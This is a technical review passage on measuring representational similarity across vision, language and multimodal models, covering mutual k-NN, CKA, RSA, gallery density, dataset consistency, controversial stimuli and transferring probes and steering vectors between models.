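The largest gallery also changes the source of the data. Its captions come from the web and may differ from Wikipedia captions in style and subject, so density may not explain the whole fall from 0.135 to 0.008. The gallery of a million pairs comes from the same collection as the queries, which avoids this problem, and the score still fell by a large amount. On that gallery, at *k* = 10, stronger language models no longer aligned better with DINOv2.

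Both results changed when *k* grew with the gallery. At *k* = *n*/100, or 150,000 neighbours among 15 million candidates, DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA agreed about as much as they did in the small gallery. The advantage of stronger language models also returned in the gallery of a million candidates.

The researchers found the same pattern for text and video and for text and audio, with galleries of up to 100,000 items. As the gallery grew, agreement fell at a fixed small *k* but stayed stable at *k* = *n*/100. With about a thousand items, stronger language models aligned slightly better with the video model but no better with the audio model. The researchers suggest that the audio captions may be too short to show a trend.

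### Several captions for one image

These galleries pair each image with one caption, although an image has many valid descriptions and a caption can fit many images. *Back into Plato's Cave* tests the effect of this with CycleReward, a dataset with 11 generated captions for each real image and 12 generated images for each text prompt. The researchers kept either the images or the texts fixed and gradually added more of the other. They counted a match whenever the retrieved item was any caption or image belonging to the right original.

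Mutual k-NN fell at *k* = 1, *k* = 10 and *k* = *n*/100, but it can fall in this way even when the models agree completely on which prompts are alike. If the gallery contains 12 images for each prompt, an image's ten nearest neighbours may all be other images of the same prompt. That prompt occurs only once among the texts, so its ten nearest neighbours are all other prompts, and the two lists have no overlap.

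The researchers therefore treat this result as a limitation of mutual k-NN, which does not distinguish disagreement between the two modalities from a difference in their density. They also tried a version that merges the items belonging to one original and varies *k* to keep each neighbourhood's radius roughly constant as the gallery grows. This version stayed stable. Huh and colleagues' proof assumes that images and descriptions correspond one to one, and their measurement also works best when they do.

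### Agreement between and within classes

The ImageNet validation set contains 50 photographs in each of 1,000 classes, so researchers can compare agreement about classes with agreement about the images within a class. *Back into Plato's Cave* used the AI model Gemini to write captions of various lengths for these photographs. It used one photograph per class as a query and enlarged the gallery from 1 to 49 photographs per class. With 500-word captions, mutual k-NN at a fixed *k* fell again, while RSA, linear CKA and mutual k-NN at *k* = *n*/100 hardly changed. In this test, global measures were therefore less sensitive to the number of inputs when the mix of classes stayed the same.

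They then compared calibrated vision-language scores with the scores that two vision models reach on the same photographs.

| Measure | Vision-language score as a share of the vision-vision score |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA, all photographs | 51–58% |
| RSA, photographs within one class | 77–85% |
| RSA, class averages | about 84% (0.79 against 0.94 for the least similar vision pair) |

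The researchers conclude that the two modalities share a coarse layout but differ in its fine structure. The table only partly supports this. If the models differed mainly on photographs of the same class, the third row should be the lowest, but it is about as high as the row for class averages. The low value is for all photographs together, and with 1,000 equal classes, about 999 in every 1,000 pairs of photographs come from different classes. The models seem to differ most in how they place an individual photograph relative to photographs of other classes, for example whether a particular husky is closer to one lorry or to one teapot. Averaging over each class removes most of these differences.

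Another of their analyses fits the conclusion better. They started with the few directions along which each representation varies most, then added the others step by step. RSA between vision and language peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. The extra directions carried more than noise, because each model's similarity to its own full representation kept rising as they were added. The fall was smaller when they used class averages instead of single photographs, so variation among photographs of the same class contributes to the disagreement.

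Longer captions raised agreement between vision and language models, but only up to 100 to 250 words, where it levelled off well below the agreement between two vision models. Six language models ordered the captions within a class very similarly, with RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98, so the captions contained fine detail that language models represent consistently. Missing detail explains part of the gap between vision and language, but probably not all of it. Even a long caption contains only what its writer, here another AI model, included.

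### Is the nearest one per cent local?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis based on its calibrated scores. Under this hypothesis, networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on a common global geometry.

*Back into Plato's Cave* disputes that this evidence is about local structure. Ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs may share only a general subject, and they are the same proportion as in the comparisons that stayed stable in every gallery. On this view, the "local" agreement that remains after calibration and the "global" agreement that doesn't both measure the same broad overlap. When the ten nearest neighbours are drawn from millions of inputs, the agreement between modalities almost disappears.

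The two papers use "local" in different senses. In *Revisiting*, a measure is local if it uses only the top of each input's list of neighbours, while in *Back into Plato's Cave* it is local if the neighbours are close in content, which depends on how many candidates there are. The second sense matters more for a hypothesis about what networks share, because a claim about neighbourhoods in general should also hold in a dense gallery. The evidence for the Aristotelian hypothesis is limited to neighbourhoods of roughly 1% or more.

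However, the objection does not explain why one trend in *Revisiting* persisted after calibration while the other weakened. Density cannot be the reason, because both trends come from the same 1,024 pairs. Looking only at the top of each list gives a different result from looking at all pairs, even if the top is coarse.

A result by Bangachev and colleagues suggests how both papers could be partly right. They prove that, in their model of inputs as weighted sums of attributes, two inputs that share enough attributes will have a high similarity in any network with low enough interference and noise. Such networks therefore largely agree on which inputs are close. But the exact order among close inputs also depends on how much weight each network gives to each attribute. In a small gallery, only a few candidates may share many attributes with a query, so two networks will tend to pick the same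 ones. In a gallery of millions, thousands may do so, and the networks can pick different sets of ten.

### Common and rare words

Networks may also agree more on inputs that resemble those common in their training data. Bangachev and colleagues tested this with single English words, because a word's frequency is easy to measure. They ranked the most frequent words by frequency and ran them through several language models and text-embedding models, which turn a text into a vector for tasks such as search. They then computed mutual k-NN at *k* = 10 over a window of 500 words, which they moved down the list 250 words at a time. Every gallery had 500 words, so the chance level was always 10/499, or about 2%.

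Agreement between language models and embedding models fell as the words became rarer, roughly linearly with 1/√*f*, where *f* is the words' relative frequency.

Bangachev and colleagues expected this form because an estimate from *m* independent observations typically has an error proportional to 1/√*m*. If a network learns a word from its occurrences in the training data, a word that is 100 times rarer should have about ten times the error.

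The error carries over to the similarities between words. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be a network's vectors for two words, scaled to length 1. Write each as *x*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ + *η*ᵢ, where *s*ᵢ is the vector without noise and the noise *η*ᵢ has a length of at most *ε*, with *ε* no greater than 1. Then

*x*₁·*x*₂ − *s*₁·*s*₂ = *x*₁·*η*₂ + *x*₂·*η*₁ − *η*₁·*η*₂.

The first two terms on the right are at most *ε* in size and the third is at most *ε*², so noise changes the similarity by no more than 3*ε*. When *ε* is proportional to 1/√*f*, so is this limit. The straight-line fall in the share of common neighbours is an empirical finding that doesn't follow from the derivation.

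Two other differences between common and rare words could have produced the trend. Language models often split rare words into several tokens, so the researchers repeated the test using only words that are a single token in every model. Many of the most common words, such as "the" and "of", have a grammatical role, so the researchers also repeated the test within a single part of speech, such as nouns. The trend persisted in both tests.

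Rare words may differ from common ones in other ways, such as how many meanings they have. The word frequencies come from a general library of word counts and may differ somewhat from those in the models' training data. Over a limited range of frequencies, other declining curves could fit about as well as 1/√*f*, so the evidence for the decline is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape. The evidence covers single words, not sentences or images.

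### Does the ranking survive a change of dataset?

The experiments with galleries and word frequencies mainly show changes in the scores themselves. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) examines how well the relative scores of model pairs carry over from one dataset to another. The researchers ran 64 vision models on 23 image datasets, including everyday objects, pets, flowers, textures, aircraft and medical images. For each dataset, they computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models. They then took two datasets at a time and correlated the scores from one with the scores from the other.

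The correlation averaged 0.756 over all pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The scores often changed considerably, but pairs of networks that were relatively similar on one dataset tended to be relatively similar on another.

Even with a correlation of 0.756, the ranking of model pairs can change considerably between datasets. If the scores from two datasets follow a joint normal distribution with this correlation, the probability that two randomly chosen pairs of models have the same order on both datasets is ½ + arcsin(0.756)/π, or about 0.77. Almost a quarter of the time, then, switching datasets changes which of the two pairs has the higher similarity score.

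Whether relative scores carry over also depends on the datasets. They were most consistent among varied collections of natural images. Scores on aircraft photographs, retinal scans of diabetic patients, and PCAM, a set of microscope images of tissue, were inconsistent with those on almost every other dataset. Scores on ImageNet were less consistent with the others than one might expect of a standard test, particularly with those on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are much smaller. A result on ImageNet is therefore a reasonable guide to relative similarity on many everyday photographs but a poor one for medical images.

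The models' training objective affected consistency the most. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, had the most consistent relative similarities, even with models of other kinds. The least consistent similarities were between supervised models, which learn to assign given labels, and image-text models such as CLIP. Model size had less effect than the objective, and architecture had little effect.

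The study suggests that labels and captions teach a model particular categories, and that its representation fits these categories too closely to carry over to datasets without them. But other explanations are possible. The researchers usually took self-supervised representations from a layer that may be further removed from the model's task, and self-supervised models are trained on very diverse tasks. Training objective and training data were also hard to separate in this sample. For example, only image-text models had learned from the very largest datasets, and all models trained on the larger version of ImageNet were supervised.

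Similarity scores between self-supervised models varied less across datasets than those between image-text models, even though the image-text models were more similar to one another. Scores also varied less for pairs with a very high or very low average CKA than for pairs in the middle. This is partly inevitable, since a score bounded between 0 and 1 has little room to vary near either end. A moderate score from a single dataset is therefore the most likely to be different on another dataset.

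The choice of dataset also affects the link between similarity and performance, which is central to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. On datasets restricted to one domain, such as flowers, models with similar representations also had similar accuracy, and no two accurate models had very different representations. On ImageNet, the link was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had low similarity. One possible explanation is that varied images offer more cues and so allow more than one successful strategy. The hypothesis may therefore hold for some datasets and fail for others.

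### Images unlike the training data

Brown, Shapiro and colleagues (2024), in *Wild Comparisons*, compared models on inputs from outside the training distribution and on small parts of it, such as a single class. The scores changed, but rankings such as "A is more similar to B than C is" changed little "for reasonable datasets".

The study of 23 datasets, which describes earlier work of this kind as limited to a few models, also found fairly stable relationships among ordinary photographs. The exceptions were mostly specialised images, some of which might not be reasonable inputs for a general vision model. The two findings are compatible if rankings are stable specifically for natural images with familiar content.

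How much the scores change also depends on the layer. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) compared ImageNet-trained classifiers that had the same design (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16 or VGG-19) but started from different random weights. They tested the networks on 17 sets of images from outside the training distribution. For each layer, they fitted a map from one network to the other, then correlated the mapped activations with the second network's actual activations on images held out from the fit. The maps were either linear, restricted to rotations and reflections, or restricted to one-to-one matches between units.

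On ordinary ImageNet images, agreement was highest in the early layers and declined with depth, though the deeper layers still had correlations above 0.5. On unfamiliar images, the early layers remained closely aligned, but the deeper layers diverged more the further the images were from the training distribution.

Some of the agreement between early layers exists before training, which makes their stability less impressive. Kapoor and colleagues also measured agreement between untrained networks, allowing for rotations and reflections. Training raised the average agreement by 145% in the first half of the layers and by 494% in the second half, so untrained networks already had about 41% of the trained level in the first half but only about 17% in the second. Early layers mostly respond to features such as edges and contrast, which occur in nearly all images. In deeper layers, more of the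 agreement comes from training, and that part also depends most on the inputs.

Training produced nearly all of this agreement in the first pass through the data, long before accuracy stopped improving. Kapoor and colleagues infer that it comes mainly from the statistics of the inputs and the design of the networks rather than from the final solution to the task. If so, it would make sense for agreement to weaken on images with different statistics. But the experiment tests networks that share a design and training set, so it doesn't measure how quickly agreement breaks down between networks of different designs or widths.

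The 23-dataset study mostly used layers near the output, where Kapoor and colleagues found that unfamiliar images had the strongest effect. Earlier layers might therefore have given more consistent scores across datasets.

### Language models on different kinds of text

For language models, much of the evidence concerns narrow changes of input. For example, agreement is lower for rare words than for common ones. Cui and colleagues changed the test language in their comparison of XLM-RoBERTa models, and similarity among the test sentences hid the expected ranking.

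*Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) compared models with 7 billion parameters on two kinds of prompt, commonsense questions about what a word in a sentence refers to (Winogrande) and programming problems (HumanEval). It presents its results as preliminary and discusses how difficult it is to measure similarity reliably. Models of that size and date are also much less capable than current ones. A ranking measured on encyclopaedia captions may not hold for code or long chains of reasoning, just as the ranking of vision models on pets did not carry over well to tissue samples.

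### Overlap in the training data

Changing the test inputs alters the score even though the networks stay the same. Training data is a separate cause of high or low agreement because it affects the networks themselves. The two causes are easy to confuse in comparisons of public models, whose training sets often overlap and may also include the test inputs.

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks on datasets that shared a chosen proportion of their examples, from none to all. The networks included image classifiers, small language models and variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct images. More shared data generally went with higher CKA. They tested the networks both on inputs like the training data and on unfamiliar ones, such as Wikipedia text for language models trained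 on Shakespeare or children's stories.

Sharing more of the task had a similar effect. Networks with more similar tasks normally also see more of the same data. To separate the two, the researchers built a set of images that each contain a coloured shape and a digit, then showed every network the same images but varied the labels. In the least similar pair, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In the most similar pair, both learned to name the shape, digit and colour together. Agreement rose with the overlap in labels. Across the experiments, agreement was strongest when networks overlapped in both data and task.

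These networks were small, and the results don't measure how much of the agreement between large public models comes from shared data. But the same mechanism could affect the main test of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Li, Vu and colleagues note that GPT, Llama and PaLM were all trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the test's 1,024 image-caption pairs. If two language models were both trained on many of the test captions or the articles around them, they may agree more on those captions than on text that neither has seen.

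## How should a claim of agreement be stated and tested?

The sentence "these two models have converged" does not specify the layers, the inputs, the measure or the number of candidates for each neighbour list. Changing any of these can turn agreement into disagreement, so people who disagree about the sentence may have different claims in mind.

### Four parts of a claim

Yao and colleagues propose that researchers who make a claim about representations should state four things:

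- the equivalence group *G*, the transformations that count as mere changes of description
- the kind of object they extract from the representation, such as a direction, a subspace or a set of neighbour lists
- the procedure *F* that produces the object
- the property *P* that they assert of it.

The claim is that applying a procedure *F* to a representation *φ* gives an object with property *P*, written *P*(*F*(*φ*)). Its truth does not depend on how the representation is described if two conditions hold for every transformation *g* in *G*. First, transforming the representation and then applying *F* must give the same object as applying *F* and then transforming the result, so *F*(*g*·*φ*) = *g*·*F*(*φ*). Second, transforming an object *m* must not change whether it has the property, so *P*(*g*·*m*) = *P*(*m*). Together, these give *P*(*F*(*g*·*φ*)) = *P*(*g*·*F*(*φ*)) = *P*(*F*(*φ*)).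 *G* must also contain every change that the architecture allows without affecting the network's function, such as the changes to queries and keys in an attention head.

Yao and colleagues discuss the finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a language model's activations governs whether it refuses a request. Arditi and colleagues computed one vector. In one experiment they added it to the activations, where its length affects the result. In another they removed the activations' component along it, where only its direction matters. Yao and colleagues accept both experiments but point out that a vector, which has a length, is a different object from a direction, which does not. The combined conclusion is therefore stronger than what either experiment establishes.

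When two layers differ in width, the group acts on each layer separately, and the object is a structure that both layers induce on shared inputs, such as neighbour lists. Two representations can induce the same structure on one input distribution and different structures on another, so Yao and colleagues add that a claim of agreement is also relative to the input distribution.

The strength of a claim of agreement can be measured by the largest group of transformations under which it still holds. CCA is invariant under invertible affine maps, linear CKA and neighbour agreement under similarity transformations, and the Procrustes distance only under isometries. For the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, an extreme choice of group can determine the answer in advance. If all invertible linear maps are allowed and there are few inputs, convergence is nearly trivial. If only isometries are allowed,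 absolute distances must match, and they generally cannot for models with different widths and objectives.

If a claim of agreement allows for a group of transformations, the whole procedure, including preprocessing, must be invariant to that group. Huh and colleagues capped extreme activations before computing neighbours. Capping acts on each unit separately, so rotating the activations beforehand can change the neighbour lists, even though mutual k-NN by itself is invariant to rotations. Their results therefore hold for a smaller group of transformations than mutual k-NN alone would allow. The claim should mention the capping step, because the trend in the BLOOMZ models that Shi and colleagues tested reversed without capping.

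### Objections to the proposal

Yao and colleagues accept that their proposal narrows some conclusions and requires an extra map between spaces for some comparisons. Avoiding this work by always declaring isometries, the smallest of the three groups, is inadmissible where the architecture allows other changes, and elsewhere it makes a claim weaker than it needs to be.

Critics could point out, and Yao and colleagues agree, that the geometry of one trained set of weights is a fact about that particular network. Any wider claim still has to meet Yao and colleagues' condition of stability across training runs.

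A third objection is that the proposal merely relabels assumptions that researchers already make. Its proponents reply by citing a dispute about whether language models represent separable concepts at right angles. Park and colleagues choose an inner product that makes these concepts orthogonal. Golechha and colleagues argue that near-right angles are common in high-dimensional spaces anyway, and that whitening, which gives all directions equal variance, can produce them. Once both sides state their geometry, they can ask the precise question of which inner product supports the claim about right angles, although the proposal does not answer it.

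Stating the group would not settle the dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis either. Yao and colleagues argue that the hypothesis already specifies the object, procedure and property, and that its truth depends on the missing group. But they classify linear CKA and mutual k-NN under the same group, and calibration greatly weakens the trend with capability for linear CKA while hardly affecting it for mutual k-NN. The dispute over whether ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs are "local" doesn't depend on the group either. Stating all four parts can end a dispute if the two sides turn out to be making different claims, or if one claim depends on an arbitrary way of writing the weights, but other disputes need new measurements.

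### One claim in full

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* provides most of the numbers for a complete example. It compares every layer of the vision model DINOv3 with every layer of the language model Qwen3-8B.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Layers | Layer 21 of DINOv3 (1,024 units) and layer 30 of Qwen3-8B (4,096 units), the best of all pairs |
| Inputs | The 1,024 Wikipedia image-caption pairs used by Huh and colleagues |
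| Procedure | Class token for images, average over tokens for captions, each vector scaled to length 1 |
| Changes ignored | Rotations, reflections and overall scale, separately in each layer |
| Measure | Mutual k-NN with *k* = 10, about 1% of the gallery |
| Score | 0.143 |
| Chance level | 10/1,023, or 0.0098, for a layer pair fixed in advance |
| Ceiling | 0.538 for two vision models, about 0.5 for two language models |

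"These two models have converged" then becomes the claim that, on these 1,024 pairs, the two layers share an average of 1.4 of an input's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance and about five for two models of the same modality. If the same-modality figure is taken as the ceiling, the score is about a quarter of the way there from chance, which is clear evidence of some agreement, though few people would call it convergence.

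Selecting the best layer pair raises the chance level, so a calibrated claim would require repeating the search on shuffled pairs. The ceiling comes from models that receive the same kind of input, but nobody has independently established that those models are alike. Two copies of one model trained from different starting weights would give a better ceiling for each modality. The set has only 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, so the score comes from a single run, with no repeated samples to show how much it varies.

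The choice of layers matters because the final layers never gave the highest score. A model can also score low even though it can match images with captions. SigLIP 2, which learned to match them, scores only 0.079 between its image and text representations on the same Wikipedia pairs.

### Repeating the comparison on inputs chosen in advance

A claim about two models in general should hold on inputs that were not used to form it. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* measured the agreement between the image and text representations of three models trained to match images with text. The inputs were the Wikipedia pairs and two collections with human-written captions, COCO (short) and DOCCI (long and detailed).

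| Model | Wikipedia | COCO | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.199 | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.079 | 0.285 | 0.258 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 0.218 | 0.407 | 0.445 |

With the same gallery size and *k* throughout, SigLIP 2 scores more than three times as high on COCO as on Wikipedia, yet the three models have the same order on every dataset. A claim about their order would therefore hold across these datasets, but one about the size of the score would not.

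The relationship between capability and agreement also varied by dataset. Across 21 language models, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had a correlation with DINOv3 agreement of 0.46 on Wikipedia and 0.66 on DOCCI. On CC3M, which has short machine-written captions, the correlation was 0.26 and not significant. Shortening the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length left a correlation of 0.59, so length alone does not explain the difference. The researchers settled on informative captions as the explanation after seeing the results, so a test of it would need to specify which new caption sets count as informative before measuring agreement.

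Without such a rule, the choice of inputs can produce almost any trend. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) sorted the same 1,024 Wikipedia images by how much four vision models disagreed about them. They padded the 1,280-unit layers with zeros to match the 1,536-unit ones, rotated all four models' layers towards a common average, and measured how far each image lay from that average in each model. Agreement between vision and language models was also higher on images where the vision models agreed with one another, in some cases twice as high as on other images.

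Hosseini and colleagues also removed a quarter of the images, chosen using only the disagreement among vision models. Removing the quarter with the most disagreement raised the vision-language score for every pair of models, and removing the quarter with the least lowered it. Both remaining sets had 768 images, so gallery size cannot explain the difference.

Changing the training data as well is a harder test. Jones and colleagues had found that image classifiers trained to resist small adversarial changes to their inputs have very similar representations. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) confirmed this on ImageNet, with measures besides CKA. But the correlation between robustness and similarity was no longer significant for models trained on different datasets. The original result may hold for ImageNet models but not for robust models in general.

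### Searching for disagreement

Instead of waiting for a dataset to reveal a difference, researchers can look for inputs on which two models disagree. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, call such inputs controversial. Suppose model A should see a 7 in an image and model B a 3. Their score for the image is the smallest of four numbers:

min{*p*_A(7), 1 − *p*_A(3), *p*_B(3), 1 − *p*_B(7)},

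where *p*_A(7) is the probability that A assigns to the presence of a 7. If A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 3, while B gives 0.8 to a 3 and 0.15 to a 7, the score is 0.8. It is high only if each model is confident of its own digit and rejects the other's.

One can find high-scoring images in a large collection or create them. Golan and colleagues started from random noise and repeatedly changed the pixels to raise the score, keeping images that reached 0.75. They did this for nine models of handwritten digits and seven models of small photographs, then asked people what they saw. Many pairs of ordinary classifiers confidently assigned different digits to images that looked meaningless to people. The digit model that best predicted people's answers overall did worse than the ordinary classifiers on natural digits. The models' ranking therefore depended on whether the images came from the usual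 distribution or were created to score highly.

That method compares outputs. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, extended it to the distances between stimuli in networks' internal representations. They trained six networks of the same design on different tasks, such as identifying faces, classifying objects and inverse rendering, which recovers the settings a graphics program used to draw a face. They then adjusted artificial faces until the networks predicted different patterns of dissimilarity.

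The procedure takes each network in turn as the source of the data. It measures how well a second copy of that network, trained from different starting weights, predicts the dissimilarities, then subtracts the score of the best competing network. A large difference means the networks differ on these faces by more than retraining alone would cause. Any search for disagreement needs this kind of control, because two copies of one network will also disagree on some inputs.

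On random faces, no network predicted people's dissimilarity judgments significantly better than all the others. On controversial faces, the inverse-rendering network beat the other five. Golan and colleagues say that controversial stimuli magnify the differences between models, and they treat scores on them as a way to compare models, not as an absolute measure of quality. They note that the inverse-rendering network had an advantage because it had learned from the same face generator that produced the test images.

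*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 864 participants and three kinds of face. Random faces often did not separate the geometries of different networks, while on controversial faces every layer's geometry was distinct from those of all layers in the other networks. With photorealistic faces from another generator, even random samples separated the models, and a network trained to identify people in real photographs did best. Agreement on random frontal faces was therefore a weak test, which could be strengthened either by searching for controversial faces or by using the photorealistic ones.

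For networks of different widths, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, search within an existing dataset. In each network, they rank all inputs by distance from input *i*. If *r*_A and *r*_B are the ranks of input *j*, the difference score is

tanh(*γ*(*r*_A − *r*_B)/min(*r*_A, *r*_B)),

where *γ* sets how quickly the score levels off. Ranks of 1 and 101 differ by as much as ranks of 500 and 600, but the fraction inside the function is −100 for the first pair and −0.2 for the second. The method therefore emphasises inputs that are close neighbours in at least one network. Clustering the scores gives groups of images that A places together and B does not, which people can then inspect. Kondapaneni and colleagues can also fit a linear map beforehand to remove differences that such a map can undo, which amounts to choosing a larger equivalence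 group.

*Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) finds small distortions of a single image for which a set of models differ most in sensitivity.

### What a searched-for input shows

One reliable counterexample refutes the claim that two models agree on all inputs, but it does not show how common the inputs on which they disagree are. A search can find an image that would occur once in a billion random draws, and the number of images it finds depends on how long it runs.

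Estimating how often two networks disagree requires a random sample. Suppose researchers fix a gallery and count the networks as disagreeing on an input when they give it no neighbours in common. If the researchers draw 1,024 inputs independently from a distribution and find no disagreement, they can be 95% confident that the networks disagree on fewer than about 0.3% of inputs from that distribution. If the true share were *p*, the chance of finding no disagreement would be (1 − *p*)^1,024, which falls to 5% at *p* = 0.0029. As with the transfer bound, this limit may not hold for a distribution in which the rare inputs are much more common.

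An unsuccessful search for disagreement is weaker evidence than a successful one. The optimisation by Golan and colleagues sometimes failed to reach the required score, which can happen either because the models agree or because the search got stuck. A thorough search that fails still makes agreement more plausible, especially if the same method finds disagreements between other models.

### Testing the measures against known differences

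A test of agreement also needs a measure that responds to differences that matter. Klabunde and colleagues' ReSi benchmark checks this with six tests, which they ran on 24 measures using 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of the tests judge the measures against the models' predictions. The other four judge them against the order of the layers or against differences that the researchers built into the training.

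The table gives results for linear CKA and Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of inputs on either list. Each cell gives values for a graph network, a language model (BERT) and an image classifier (ResNet-18), in that order. For the tests of training differences, the values measure how well the similarity scores separate pairs trained alike from pairs trained differently, where 1 is perfect. For the other tests, the values are rank correlations. Higher is better in every row.

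| What the measure should track | Linear CKA | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 0.27, −0.06, 0.36 | 0.28, 0.17, −0.11 |
| Difference in individual predictions | 0.58, 0.48, 0.30 | 0.42, 0.54, 0.36 |
| Training on correct or random labels | 0.66, 0.59, 1.00 | 0.43, 0.35, 1.00 |
| Reliance on an artificial clue | 1.00, 0.38, 1.00 | 0.83, 0.64, 1.00 |
| Amount of altered training data | 0.75, 0.61, 0.90 | 0.88, 0.39, 0.79 |
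| Distance between layers | 0.89, 0.96, 0.87 | 0.97, 0.96, 0.55 |

No similarity measure ranks first for every type of data. Over all tests, CKA ranks first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, while Jaccard similarity ranks first for images. Normalisation also affects the results. Two versions of the Procrustes measure differ only in whether they first remove the overall size of the activations. For the graph network, the version that removes it has a correlation of 0.63 with differences in predictions, and the other has −0.18.

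The benchmark is a limited guide to comparisons across widths. Its tests between networks compare models with the same architecture, so they do not show which measure works best when widths differ. Most of the tests use only the last hidden layer, and Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully control what the models learn.

Two models' representations are not always less similar where their predictions disagree. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* found that representations were more similar on inputs where the models' predictions disagreed than on inputs where they agreed, according to measures that use all pairs of inputs. Researchers looking for a particular kind of difference should therefore first check that their measure detects it in models known to have it.

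### Carrying a finding from one model to another

Suppose a researcher has found a direction in model A that indicates whether a request is harmful and wants to know if model B has one too. A high similarity score on relevant requests makes this more likely, so B is worth testing. If the score compares neighbours, it is also a reason to expect B to group similar requests together. A high score does not justify assuming that B has a matching unit or attention head, or that B uses the information in the same way. As the four-input example showed, a target can be impossible to decode from one layer and easy to decode from another even when their CKA is 0.98.

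A low score removes the reason to assume that the finding carries over to B, but does not show that it fails there. Stretching a layer's activations can lower CKA without removing any information, and a direction can exist in both models even if most of their geometry differs, so the researcher has to test the finding itself in B.

The test depends on the type of finding. A linear probe reads a property from the activations through a weighted sum, while a steering vector is added to them to change the model's behaviour. Let *S* be a fitted matrix that maps A's activations to B's, and *T* one that maps B's to A's. A steering vector *v* becomes *Sv* in B. A probe with weights *w* reads B's activations after *T* converts them, so its weights become *T*ᵀ*w*. Using the same rule for both would confuse two kinds of object that Yao and colleagues distinguish.

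*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tests such transfers directly by moving probes between two sizes of Pythia model and steering vectors, which change the language of a response, between two sizes of Gemma 2. Steering transferred well for some languages and poorly for others, with few cases in between. A single similarity score for the two Gemma models could not have shown which languages would transfer well.

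*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) sets out a test that treats probing and steering separately. It sets the pass/fail rule for each hypothesis before the experiments, then classifies each pair of models as sharing the probe, the steering direction, both or neither, or as inconclusive. A pass for the probe would justify using it to read the same property in model B on similar inputs. Using the steering direction to control B would require a separate pass for steering.
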